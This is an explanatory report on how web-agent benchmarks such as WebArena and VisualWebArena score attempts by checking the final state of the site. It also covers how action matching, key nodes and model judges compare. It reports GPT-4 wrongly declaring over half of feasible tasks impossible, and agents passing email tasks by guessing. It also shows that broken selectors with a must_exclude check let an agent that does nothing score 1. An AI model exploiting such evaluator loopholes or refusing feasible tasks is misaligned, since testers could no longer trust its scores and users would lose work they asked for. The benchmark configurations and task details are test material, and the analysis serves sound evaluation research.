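# Scoring web agents by the final state of the page: how execution-based reward functions work and how far they can be trusted

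## What is a web agent, and what does it mean to score one?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading and operating web pages. A person writes the task in ordinary language, such as "buy the cheapest red blanket in this shop". A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then chooses browser actions one at a time until it declares the task finished. Researchers call the written task the intent, and they call the full record of what the agent saw and did in one attempt the trajectory.

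Scoring an agent means deciding, for each attempt, whether it achieved the intent. A person could judge every attempt, but a test with hundreds of tasks, repeated for each new model, needs a program to do it, called the reward function. It takes an attempt and returns a number, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system using such numbers, and the same function can be used for both training and testing. An execution-based reward function checks the results of the attempt, such as an order in the shop's records or a changed price, and ignores the clicks that led to them.

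Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) from Carnegie Mellon University score web agents this way. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks to perform on working copies of several websites. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) adds 910 tasks that an agent can solve only by understanding pictures or the look of a page.

### A web page as a tree

A browser receives a page as HTML, which is text with tags that mark what each part is: `<h1>` opens a heading, `<p>` a paragraph. From this text the browser builds a tree of objects in memory, the Document Object Model or DOM, and then uses the tree to display the page, as MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, explains. An element that sits inside another in the HTML becomes its child in the tree. Here is a fragment of a made-up order page:

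```html
<div class="order">
  <h1>Order 1042</h1>
  <p class="item">Red fleece blanket</p>
  <p class="total">$14.99</p>
</div>
```

The `div` is the parent, and the heading and the two paragraphs are its children. To find one of them, a program can use a CSS selector, a short pattern that matches elements in the tree. Designers use CSS to specify colours and fonts, and selectors tell the browser which elements a style applies to. MDN's *Basic CSS selectors* lists the simple forms. A bare tag name matches every element of that type, a dot followed by a name matches every element of that class, and a hash sign followed by a name matches the one element with that ID. So `p` matches both paragraphs above, while `.total` matches only the element on the fourth line, whose text is "$14.99". Reward functions use selectors to find the part of a page they have to check.

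### What the agent receives and what it can do

At each step, a WebArena agent receives the address of the current page, the list of open tabs and the content of the tab in front. Zhou and colleagues offer that content as the DOM in raw HTML, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which browsers derive from the DOM for screen readers and similar aids. Each object in that tree has a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state, such as checked or unchecked, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. Zhou and colleagues gave their own agents the accessibility tree, which leaves out much of the DOM's bulk and keeps most of its structure. One line of it might read `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'`, where the agent can use the number to refer to the button.

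Koh and colleagues added a fourth form, called Set-of-Marks, for models that accept images. A script draws a box and an identifying number around every interactive element on the screenshot. The agent can then select a small picture in a crowded grid by its number instead of estimating its coordinates. In about a quarter of the VisualWebArena tasks, the intent also includes one or more images.

The agent can click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address, or go back, as a person with a mouse and keyboard would. One more action, `stop`, ends the attempt. In the brackets after `stop`, the agent puts its answer if the intent was a question, or "N/A" if it judges the task impossible. Zhou and colleagues also end an attempt after 30 steps, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent has repeated one action more than three times on an unchanged page.

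The agent's screen at the end of an attempt can differ from what the site has stored. When a customer places an order, the shop writes a record to a database on its server. The confirmation page only displays that record, so the order remains if the customer closes the tab. If an agent types a new price into a form but stops before pressing "Save", the screen shows the new price while the shop still has the old one. In scoring, the final state therefore covers both the browser and the website at the end of the attempt, including stored data that no open page displays.

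### States, actions and reward in symbols

Zhou and colleagues write the environment as E = ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. T is the transition function, T: S × A → S, which maps a state and an action to the next state. At step t the environment is in state sₜ and the agent receives an observation oₜ. It chooses an action aₜ on the basis of the intent, that observation and the history of earlier observations and actions. The website's own code then determines the result:

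sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Koh and colleagues call the same structure a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that oₜ shows only part of sₜ. The agent sees a page or two, while the state includes all of the shop's records.

T is deterministic, so the same action on a website in the same state always has the same result. The agent's choice of action can still vary. Zhou and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, at which a model samples its output at random from likely options, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another from an identical start.

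The reward function in VisualWebArena is R: S × A → {0, 1}. It returns 1 at the final step if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds the right blanket but abandons the checkout on the last page gets the same 0 as one that never left the front page; Koh and colleagues mention finer-grained scores as a direction for later work. The formula includes the action as well as the state because the last action may contain an answer, which doesn't change the website. Zhou and colleagues define the function more broadly, as r(a₁…aₙ, s₁…sₙ), over all the actions and states of an attempt with n steps. In principle, a reward function can then use the middle of an attempt as well as its end, but in their worked example, a task to publish a forum post, the function starts from the last state and looks up the newest post.

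An agent's success rate is the average of these ones and zeros over all the tasks of the benchmark.

### The copied websites and their starting state

Zhou and colleagues chose their sites by sorting about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories. They built a site for each of the four most prominent: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for collaborative software development and the administration pages of an online store. The sites run on open-source software and contain data from real counterparts. The shop has about 90,000 products, and the forum has 127,390 posts in 95 sections modelled on Reddit's. The agent can also use a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. It starts out logged in as a user with an existing history, which on the shopping site is more than 35 orders over two years. VisualWebArena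 reuses the shop and the forum and adds a classified-advertisements site with 65,955 listings.

Copies are less realistic than live sites because nobody else is buying or posting while the agent works. Zhou and colleagues used them anyway because live websites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs and change their content without notice, so two agents tested a month apart would face different tasks. Testers can also undo everything an agent has done on a copy, which is almost never possible on a live site. Each WebArena site runs in a Docker container, a self-contained package that holds the site's code and database. To reset the site, the tester deletes the running container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

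Scoring by final state depends on resetting the site between attempts. If one agent puts a green polo shirt on the wish list and nobody resets the shop, the next agent given the same task can stop at once and score 1, because the shirt is already there. To rule this out, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, restored the sites before each of the three rounds in which agents attempted the same web tasks. Leftover changes can also turn a correct attempt into a failure. If an agent bought shampoo in an earlier task, the recorded answer to "When was the last time I bought shampoo" is out of date.

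Zhou and colleagues supply reset scripts and point out that many tasks only read data and need no reset afterwards, but their benchmark does not enforce a reset between tasks. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) criticise WebArena and VisualWebArena for this, because changes from one task can contaminate later ones. Their own benchmark resets the application before every task.

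Software that runs on somebody else's servers is harder to restore. *SCUBA* (2025) tests agents on Salesforce, a commercial customer-management platform, where a full reset would mean creating a new account. Instead, the benchmark's developers download the configuration files in advance and, after each task, restore the ones the agent changed. Even that is impossible in a real user's account because, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

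### Three kinds of task, and tasks that nobody can complete

Both teams wrote their intents as templates with blanks. "Create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" becomes several tasks once the annotator fills in the names of the sites. WebArena has 241 templates, or 3.3 tasks per template on average, and VisualWebArena has 314, or 2.9 per template (Kerboua and colleagues count 233). Tasks from one template can differ in difficulty. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, copying a single GitLab repository is simple, but copying every repository that belongs to Facebook means repeating the operation many times. Still, WebArena's 812 tasks are less varied than 812 separately written tasks would be, which is why Kerboua and colleagues wrote a separate template for each of their tasks.

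Zhou and colleagues sort their tasks into three categories, which differ in where the result ends up. In an information-seeking task, such as the question about shampoo, the agent has to find something out, often across several pages, and the result is the text of its answer. In a site-navigation task, the agent has to reach a particular page or item. For example, "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" is complete when the browser shows the right list. (A merge request is a proposal to add one's changes to a shared software project.) The result is in the browser, and the site's data may be unchanged. The third category covers tasks that create or change something, such as publishing a post, deleting a reviewer's comments or altering a privacy setting, and the result is in the site's stored data.

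Some tasks have no solution. For example, OneStopShop's website gives no telephone number, so the correct response to "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop" is "N/A". Zhou and colleagues included such tasks to test whether an agent will invent an answer. VisualWebArena has 46 of them, 5.1% of the total, and Koh and colleagues require the agent to state why the task is impossible.

### The first scores

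The best agent in the original WebArena experiments used GPT-4, prompted to reason in writing before each action. It completed 117 of 812 tasks, or 14.41%. Human testers completed 78.24%. On VisualWebArena, the best agent in the main experiments used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with Set-of-Marks screenshots. It completed 16.4% of the tasks, while humans completed 88.7%. GPT-4 without access to images completed 7.25%.

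The gap on WebArena is real, but the two figures come from somewhat different tests. The human testers were five computer science graduate students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They already knew what a merge request was, which many people don't. A sentence in their instructions told them to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. With that sentence in its prompt, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored only 11.70%. Zhou and colleagues obtained the 14.41% by deleting the sentence, but GPT-4 then recognised only 44.44% of the impossible tasks, down from 77.78%.

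About half of the human failures on WebArena came from misreading the intent or from incomplete work, such as giving a travel distance when the question was about travel time, or a customer's name without the email address. Koh and colleagues tested seven college students on 230 tasks and found similar mistakes. One student put an item in the shopping cart when the task was to add it to the wish list. Others searched for a particular picture for five or ten minutes and gave up, assuming that the task was impossible. Human performance was therefore below 100% on both benchmarks. Agents have since reached the human level on WebArena, where the system in *cotomi Act* (2026) completed 80.4% of the tasks in the human study.

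## Why check the final state instead of the sequence of actions?

The success rates above don't depend on which actions an agent took on a website. The main alternative is action matching, in which a person records one correct way of doing the task and a program compares the agent's actions with the recording step by step. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large dataset built for this purpose, which shows both why the method is attractive and where it goes wrong.

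### How action matching works

Deng and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to invent tasks for 137 real websites and demonstrate them in a browser. At each step, the annotator clicked on an element and then told the recording tool what to do with it. The tool saved a snapshot of every page. The researchers threw out 61 of the 2,411 tasks and deleted unnecessary steps from others. Each of the remaining 2,350 tasks has one reference trajectory (the recorded correct sequence of actions), with an average length of 7.3 actions.

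Each action in the recording pairs an element with an operation. The operation is Click, Type or Select Option, and the last two also need a value, such as "New York". To test a model at a given step, the program gives it the task, the snapshot of the page and the recorded actions up to that point. The model then has to produce the next action.

Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the model picks the right element. A button and the text inside it often do the same thing when clicked, so Deng and colleagues wrote a rule that finds the nearest clickable element around the recorded one and accepts that element and everything visible inside it. Operation F1 compares the words of the predicted operation with those of the recorded one. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the recording) and recall (the share of recorded words that are in the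 prediction). If the recording has "Type New York" and the model answers "Type New York City", precision is 3/4, recall is 3/3, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are right, and a task succeeds only if every step does. The operation score means little on its own, because most of the recorded operations are clicks. A model that always answers "Click" gets an operation score of over 80%, according to *Ponder & Press* (2024).

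A model can get many steps right and still fail most tasks. On new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the highest step success in the original experiments got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks right.

### Correct routes that count as errors

In this kind of test the model never operates a website. If its action differs from the recorded one, the program marks an error and moves on to the next recorded page, as though the model had followed the recording. Suppose a model would open the size guide, go back and then order the right shirt. It gets an error for opening the size guide, and the test can't establish whether the order would have gone through. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a correct attempt by another path can count as a failure (a false negative), because their snapshots cover only the pages that the annotator visited.

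If a registration form has five independent fields, so that filling in one doesn't change the others, an agent can complete them in 5! = 120 different orders. All 120 leave the same five values in the form, but the reference trajectory contains only one of these orders and leaves out the other 119 correct ones.

An agent that always enters the right values but picks among the empty fields at random has a 1/5 chance of matching the recording at the first step, then 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The product of these is 1/120, so it passes the task about 0.8% of the time. Its average step success is (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 5, or about 46%. An agent that fills in the form from bottom to top matches only at the fifth step, when one field is left, so its average step success is 20%. A check of the final state gives both agents a 1 because all five values are correct.

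Most people and models fill in a form from top to bottom, so field order matters less often than the number 120 implies. Differences in how an agent reaches a page are probably more common. To find a red blanket, one agent types "red blanket" into the shop's search box. Another opens the menu, goes to Bedding, then to Blankets, and ticks a box for the colour. The routes differ in length and may share no page until the blanket's, so a step-by-step comparison fails at the first step. If both routes led to the five-field form, there would be 240 correct trajectories. A benchmark can store more than one reference trajectory, but each independent choice multiplies the number of routes.

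Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, measured the effect. They scored four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks against the recordings, then ran the agents on the live websites while a person watched and judged whether each attempt succeeded. SeeAct is their own agent, built on GPT-4V.

| Agent | Matches every recorded step | At most one mismatch | Succeeds on the live site |
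|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web recordings | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct went from 3 successes in 90 under matching to 34 on the live sites. The ranking also changed, with FLAN-T5-XL ahead of both GPT-4 and the unaided SeeAct in matching but last on the live sites. Allowing one mismatch doesn't correct the ranking. FLAN-T5-XL probably did better in matching because it had learned from recordings made in the same way as the test recordings and had picked up the annotators' habits.

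Alternative routes don't explain the whole gap. On a live site, an agent can also undo a mistake and carry on, which the recorded test doesn't allow. Zheng and colleagues also had to update the dates in some tasks and replace others that no longer worked, but a few replacements are unlikely to explain a difference of 31 tasks in 90.

### The precedent of testing code

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for checking results in WebArena. It is more reliable than comparing the text of action sequences, and it allows for the different valid ways to complete any sufficiently complex task. They call their standard functional correctness and cite earlier work on computer-generated code, where researchers had faced the same choice.

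In Python, `max(xs)` and `sorted(xs)[-1]` both return the largest number in a list, though the second does so by sorting the list and taking the last item. A test that supplies the list 3, 9, 4 and expects 9 accepts both. Comparing each program's text with `max(xs)` would reject the second program and rate `min(xs)`, which returns the smallest number, as nearly right.

An agent that enters a new price but never presses "Save" can match every recorded step except the last, so it scores high on step success even though it failed the task. Averaged step scores can be too generous as well as too harsh. Zhou and colleagues cite the work on code to support their claim that checking the final state is more reliable. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues is more direct evidence because it concerns web agents and the same set of tasks.

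Some web benchmarks rewarded outcomes before WebArena. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) named a well-defined reward as one of the main challenges in turning the web into a testing ground, and introduced MiniWoB, a set of miniature web tasks. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended it to MiniWoB++, whose pages measure 160 by 210 pixels and hold small jobs such as ticking certain boxes or forwarding an email. The agent gets +1 at the end if it has done the job correctly and −1 if it hasn't. Liu and colleagues used human demonstrations to narrow down what the agent tried during training, but not to score it.

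Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, applied the idea to a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon. The agent receives an instruction, looks around the shop and buys one item. The reward depends on the item:

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. Yao and colleagues turn this into two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a waterproof pair in the right colour for $80, but with hard soles, gets 3/4. The factor r_type lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Without it, an agent told to buy butter could score well by buying plant-based meat, because both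 may be "cruelty-free", "non-GMO" and sold in packs of two.

Zhou and colleagues credit both MiniWoB++ and WebShop with testing functional correctness, but neither with a realistic environment or diverse tasks. WebArena improved on them by checking outcomes on full-scale websites.

### When many outcomes are acceptable

Each WebShop instruction was written from one particular product, but an agent can get the full reward for a different one because, as Yao and colleagues point out, many items satisfy "I want a red shirt". A task is open-ended in this sense when more than one final state would fulfil it. This doesn't depend on the number of routes. The red shirt task has many correct results, with several routes to each, but all 120 routes through the five-field form lead to the same correct result.

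A check for such a task has to test for a property. If the intent is "order a green hoodie under $10", the evaluator (the code that runs the checks) should test whether the ordered item is a hoodie, is green and cost less than $10. In the notation used earlier, the acceptable final states form a subset G of the set of all states S, and the reward is 1 if the attempt ends in G. A check for one product number shrinks G to the orders for that hoodie and fails every other correct purchase. The price is a number in the shop's records, but the colour may appear only in the photograph, in which case the evaluator can ask a vision model about it.

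The description of the property can still be wrong. WebShop's attributes come from characteristic two-word phrases in product titles and descriptions, so a shoe with soft soles can miss credit for them if its listing uses other words. A check for the hoodie that tests only the price and the word "green" will also accept a green sock.

For some tasks, nobody can write a suitable property to check. If the task is "Find a birthday present that my sister will like", a program can confirm that the agent ordered something within the budget, but not that the sister will like it. For a summary of a blanket's reviews, it can confirm that the summary mentions shrinking in the wash, but not that it fairly represents what the buyers wrote. Benchmark designers tend to leave such tasks out, or to rewrite vague ones until there is something to check. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore evidence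 of how well an agent does tasks with a checkable result, but much weaker evidence of how well it does the other tasks people might give it.

### What action matching does better

Action matching needs only saved pages, not a working website. Deng and colleagues could therefore cover 137 commercial sites, none of which would have let them inspect its database or reset it after each attempt. Their annotators could also record tasks that nobody should carry out for practice, such as scheduling an appointment or posting a comment. For such a step, the annotator chose "Click (Fake)", and the tool recorded the click without performing it, which left no final state to check.

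Step scores also distinguish between agents that fail nearly every task. In the Mind2Web experiments, one simple model completed none of the tasks from familiar websites but got 17.5% of the steps right, while a stronger model of similar size got 41.0% of steps and 4.0% of tasks right. On harder tasks, both might have completed none. This also matters for training, where, as Liu and colleagues note, an agent rewarded only for complete success stops learning if it never happens to succeed.

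A recording can show what kind of mistake an agent makes, as well as where. Zheng and colleagues suspected that GPT-4V could often describe the right action but couldn't find the right element on the page. On 30 tasks, it matched 39.1% of the recorded steps when it had to choose the element from a list, and 61.9% when a person read its description of the action and located the element for it. Finding the element was therefore a large part of the problem, which a final score of 0 for each failed attempt would not have shown.

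These advantages keep the method in use. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) still scores agents for phone apps step by step against reference trajectories. Other recent work looks at both the route and the outcome. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) adds human trajectories to WebArena tasks and measures, among other things, how well an agent returns to the human's sequence after leaving it. *DetourBench* (2026) compares the length of an attempt with the smallest number of actions that any permitted route requires, so it doesn't need a preferred route. In its tests of five models on 25 tasks, all the models solved eight of the tasks every time but differed in how efficiently they solved them.

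The sequence of actions can also show that an agent guessed. In an email task in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), the reference solution takes seven actions, which include opening two similar conversations to rule them out before starring the right one. Two agents starred the right conversation in four and three actions, without gathering enough information to know it was the right one. Both attempts count as successes by their final state. Action matching would have marked both down, but it would also have marked down a well-founded shortcut.

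### Checking the points that every route must pass

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise meant to work on live websites. It checks an agent's attempt at "key nodes", the steps that the agent must take whichever path it follows. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site. An agent can start from the site's home page or from a search engine, and it can filter by genre before or after it sorts by popularity. Every route requires it to reach the page of upcoming films, apply the filter and sort the list, so the task has three key nodes.

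At each key node, a program checks the page's address, the element the agent used or the value it entered. Pan and colleagues used the address wherever they could, because a new page layout often breaks tests that depend on a particular element. The agent earns a point for each key node it reaches and completes the task if it reaches them all. The best agent, based on GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the key nodes and completed 23.1% of the tasks.

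To build their dataset, Pan and colleagues retried 780 Mind2Web tasks on the live sites. In the year since Mind2Web's release, 96 had stopped working. The researchers dropped another 142 because the task was ambiguous or because they couldn't clearly define its key nodes. That is about a fifth of the tasks that still worked, which suggests that success is often hard to define, even for tasks that people had already demonstrated.

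They also repeated the comparison between recordings and live sites, using 40 tasks. On the recordings, MindAct, the agent Deng and colleagues had trained on Mind2Web, matched 44.3% of steps, against 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached 25.5% of the key nodes, against 41.1% for GPT-4. This reversal agrees with Zheng and colleagues' result, although changes to the websites since the recordings may have hurt MindAct more than GPT-4.

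Pan and colleagues argue against checking only the end of an attempt. Passing the last key node was enough to establish success in only 46 of their 104 test tasks, and in the other 58 the program also needed information about earlier steps. They conclude that checking the final state is inadequate on websites that the tester cannot fully reproduce. On such websites, the tester sees the browser but not the stored data, and a last click on "Submit" may not show what the agent entered two pages before. On a WebArena site, however, the evaluator can look up the resulting record. A full check of the final state can also combine several tests, whereas the count of 46 is based on one key node per task.

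Key nodes reduce the problem of alternative routes but don't remove it. An annotator has to decide which steps are unavoidable, and an agent that finds the list of films through a page the annotator overlooked will miss a key node and fail. The tests also need upkeep, and Pan and colleagues had to repair 18 tasks in three months.

### The human recording as a guide to the outcome

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again uses complete human trajectories, but for a different purpose. Its 153 tasks run on 144 live websites and include purchases, reservations and job applications. A person completed each task once and identified the final request, the message the browser sends to submit the order or application. When an agent sends the same kind of request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the company's server. The order is never placed, so the contents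 of the request have to be used in place of the final state.

A model judge, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, then receives the task, the human's trajectory, the agent's trajectory and the blocked request, and returns pass or fail. The judge uses the human's trajectory to determine which values the request should contain and what the end of the task looks like. The agent can take any route to an equivalent end, so this method still uses a recording but avoids the false negatives that Mind2Web produced by requiring agents to follow the recorded actions.

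The best of the eight models in the main test, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the tasks. The full recordings showed that, for six of the eight models, many failed attempts reached the final confirmation and stopped without submitting anything.

The judge is the weak point. Zhang and colleagues had a person review all 153 attempts by each of two models. The person agreed with the judge on 93.46% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.97% for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they agreed only on failures, since the judge passed 10 attempts and the person passed 13 different ones. A judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with the person more often, on 91.5% of verdicts. GPT-5.4's success rate was 6.5% according to the judge and 8.5% according to the person, and these rates are close only because the disagreements in one direction nearly cancel those in the other.

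## How does an evaluator find what it has to check?

On a copied website, a program can look up the outcome of an attempt directly, without a human recording or a model judge, as long as the check specifies where to look. In WebArena and VisualWebArena, a check therefore pairs a page's URL with a locator, an expression that selects the part of the page to examine. An annotator writes both before any agent tries the task.

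### One check from start to finish

One VisualWebArena task comes with a picture of a man and the intent "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list". The right item is a green polo shirt. Koh and colleagues give this task the URL `/wishlist` and the locator `.wishlist .product-image-photo`. The space in the locator means "inside", so it matches every element of the class `product-image-photo` that sits inside an element of the class `wishlist`. After the agent stops, the evaluator does the following:

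1. It turns `/wishlist` into a full address on the tester's copy of the shop.
2. It opens that page in the browser the agent was using, where the agent's user is still logged in.
3. It runs the locator on the page's DOM and gets back the product pictures on the wish list.
4. It hands the pictures to a comparison, which returns 1 or 0. Here the comparison asks a vision model whether the picture shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. For text, it would look for certain words.

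The evaluator opens the wish list itself, so it doesn't matter which page the agent stopped on. An agent would normally add the shirt from the shirt's own page and might stop there, where the wish list isn't visible.

The evaluator loads a fresh copy of the page, which contains only what the site has stored, so a price that the agent typed but never saved doesn't count.

A check of page content can work even if the agent never used the website's pages. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can call a site's API, the interface other programs use to exchange data with it. Baya can publish a forum post without filling in the form. Its developers kept WebArena's checks of page content because the post appears on the forum however it was published. A check for the browser's request to the forum would miss a post made through the API.

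The evaluation also doesn't depend on the agent declaring that it has finished. In OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_env*, which runs web tasks with WebArena's scoring method, the evaluation runs after the agent either stops or runs out of steps. An agent that orders the right blanket and then keeps browsing the shop until its last step can still score 1.

The evaluator shares the agent's browser, so if the agent logged out after adding the shirt, the evaluator would probably get a login form instead of the wish list, and the check would fail.

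### Which page to open

A fixed address works when the annotator knows where the result will appear. The wish list is always at `/wishlist`, and a product's page keeps its address when the price changes. Each tester runs the copied sites on a different machine, so the annotator writes a placeholder for the site, as in `__REDDIT__/f/Karaoke`. According to the setup instructions by Zhou and colleagues, the tester sets the real addresses once, and a script generates one configuration file for each task.

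Even a fixed address can be wrong. Lh-Ty's bug report *Incorrect Ground Truth URLs for Tasks #584, #407, and #408* describes three cases. Two of the tasks told the agent to upvote the newest post in a forum section, but their checks opened older posts, probably because the annotator had sorted the section by popularity ("Hot") instead of date. An agent that upvoted the newest post would fail both checks. In the third task, the address lacked `/edit` at the end.

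For site-navigation tasks, the evaluator checks the address of the page where the agent stopped. The task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" is complete if the browser is at `gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`, where `byteblaze` is the agent's user name. The evaluator doesn't open any pages itself, because opening the list would show only that the list exists. Since only the final page counts, an agent that finds the list and then opens one of the merge requests fails.

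Neither approach is enough when the agent creates something new. A shop gives each order a number when the customer places it, and the address of the order's page contains that number. The annotator can't look up the address in advance because the order doesn't exist yet. The next order number is predictable in principle on a freshly reset copy of the site, because the site always responds in the same way. But if an agent orders the wrong blanket, notices and then orders the right one, the wrong order gets the predicted number and the right order gets the next one.

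A state-dependent URL is not known until the attempt is over, so the annotator names a function that computes it then. The prefix `func:` marks such an entry. In the public code, for example, `shopping_get_latest_order_url` requests the shop's orders from its API, sorted newest first, and builds the URL of the first order's page.

This function relies on the newest order being the agent's, which is safe on the copy because nobody else shops there. If the agent orders nothing, the function still returns the address of an old order from the simulated customer's history, and the comparison has to reject it. If the agent buys the right blanket and then a lamp, the evaluator opens the lamp order and fails the attempt. That is reasonable when nobody asked for a lamp, but the check would also fail an agent that had been asked to place both orders.

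### What the locator selects

Zhou and colleagues used several kinds of locator, depending on what was feasible for the task.

The kind they illustrate in detail is a line of JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. On the made-up order page from the start of this report, `document.querySelector('.total').outerText` returns "$14.99". Here `.total` is a CSS selector, and `outerText` is the element's text without the tags.

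A locator can also call the site's API. WebArena's public code includes a function that requests the reviews of a given product and returns the rating in the latest one. The annotator doesn't have to know where the product page displays that rating or which page of reviews it's on.

A database query goes straight to the stored records. In a simplified shop database, it might look like this:

```sql
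SELECT price FROM products WHERE code = 'B0983XCYK6';
```

The query returns the price even if no page displays it, and a new page layout doesn't affect the query. But the annotator needs access to the database and has to know how the site's developers organised it.

*ScaleWoB* (2026), a collection of artificial apps for testing agents, takes a similar approach. In its published example, the evaluator reads the app's own store of orders and settings and never selects anything on a page. The task is to buy a book and send it to a particular person, so the evaluator searches the stored orders for the book's title and then checks whether the delivery address contains the person's name.

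If the annotator leaves the locator empty, the evaluator takes the content of the whole page. This option requires the least work but gives the least precise check. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent has to change the price of a white car to $25,000 in its listing and update the description to match. A search of the whole page for "$25,000" would succeed even if the agent made only one of these changes. To confirm both, the evaluator needs one locator for the price and another for the description.

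### When a selector matches nothing, or too much

`document.querySelector` returns only the first match on the page. If there is no match, it returns `null`, JavaScript's value for "nothing", and reading text from `null` causes an error. WebArena's public code catches the error and continues with an empty text.

An empty text can pass or fail, depending on the comparison. A check that requires the word "Red" fails because an empty text doesn't contain it. But Koh and colleagues also have a comparison called `must_exclude`, which gives 1 unless it finds a forbidden word. An empty text contains no forbidden words, so every attempt passes when the locator is broken. For example, if the task is to remove "fragile" from a product description and the selector has a typo, an agent that does nothing gets a 1.

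Mistakes are harder to notice when a selector matches several elements. If a forum marks every post in a list with the same class, `querySelector` returns the post at the top of the list, whoever wrote it. The annotator can use `querySelectorAll` to get all the matches, but then has to decide whether one or all of them must meet the condition.

The same decision comes up with stored data. In the *ScaleWoB* example, the program looks for the book with `find`, which returns the first order with that title. If an agent sends the book to the wrong person and then orders another copy for the right one, the verdict depends on which order comes first in the store. For a task to redeem a voucher, the same listing uses `some`, which accepts any matching transaction.

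### The post about a car in NYC

One WebArena intent is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC" on the forum. The agent has to choose a suitable section, write the post and submit it. The evaluator by Zhou and colleagues checks that the post's address contains `/f/nyc`, the section for New York City, and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

In the format of WebArena's configuration files, the check looks roughly like this:

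```json
"eval": {
  "eval_types": ["url_match", "program_html"],
  "reference_url": "__REDDIT__/f/nyc",
  "program_html": [
    {
      "url": "func:reddit_get_post_url('__last_url__')",
      "locator": "document.querySelector('.submission__inner').outerText",
      "required_contents": {"must_include": ["a car in NYC"]}
    }
  ]
}
```

The field `eval_types` lists the evaluators that the task needs. There are three types. `string_match` tests the agent's written answer, `url_match` tests the address at which the browser ended up, and `program_html` tests the content of a page. These definitions come from *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same types for 532 more laborious tasks on the same websites. The task here has no written answer, so it needs only `url_match` and `program_html`.

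Suppose the agent publishes its post in the right section. The forum then shows the post at an address such as `/f/nyc/130001/do-i-need-a-car` (the number is made up), and the agent stops. `url_match` finds `/f/nyc` in that address and returns 1.

For `program_html`, the evaluator replaces `__last_url__` with the same address, and the function `reddit_get_post_url` shortens it to the part that identifies the post, `/f/nyc/130001/`. The evaluator opens that page and reads the text of the first element with the class `submission__inner`, which holds the post. If the text is "Do I need a car in NYC?", it contains the required words, so the result is 1.

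Unlike the function for orders, this one depends on the page where the agent stops. Zhou and colleagues obtain the address of the "latest post" from the last state of the attempt, and the public code does this by reading the browser's current address, without querying the forum for the newest post. An agent that publishes a correct post and then returns to the forum's front page therefore fails, because that address doesn't point to a post. Querying the forum for the user's newest post would fix this for `program_html`, but `url_match` would also have to use the address returned by the query.

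### How the results combine

The evaluator multiplies the results. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, which reproduces the original scoring method, describes the rule as a product of the three evaluators' scores:

score = s_string × s_URL × s_page

If a task doesn't use one of the evaluators, the score leaves out that evaluator's factor. In the public code, s_page is a product with one factor for each required text in each `program_html` entry. Since each factor is 1 or 0, the score is 1 only if every check succeeds. If the agent puts the right question in the wrong section, the score is 0 × 1 = 0.

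Multiplying the scores of separate checks can express "and" but not "or". If two results are equally acceptable, the annotator has to put both inside a single check, as Koh and colleagues do for the white car with "$25000 OR $25,000". There is no equally simple way to let the agent post in either of two forum sections when each section requires different words.

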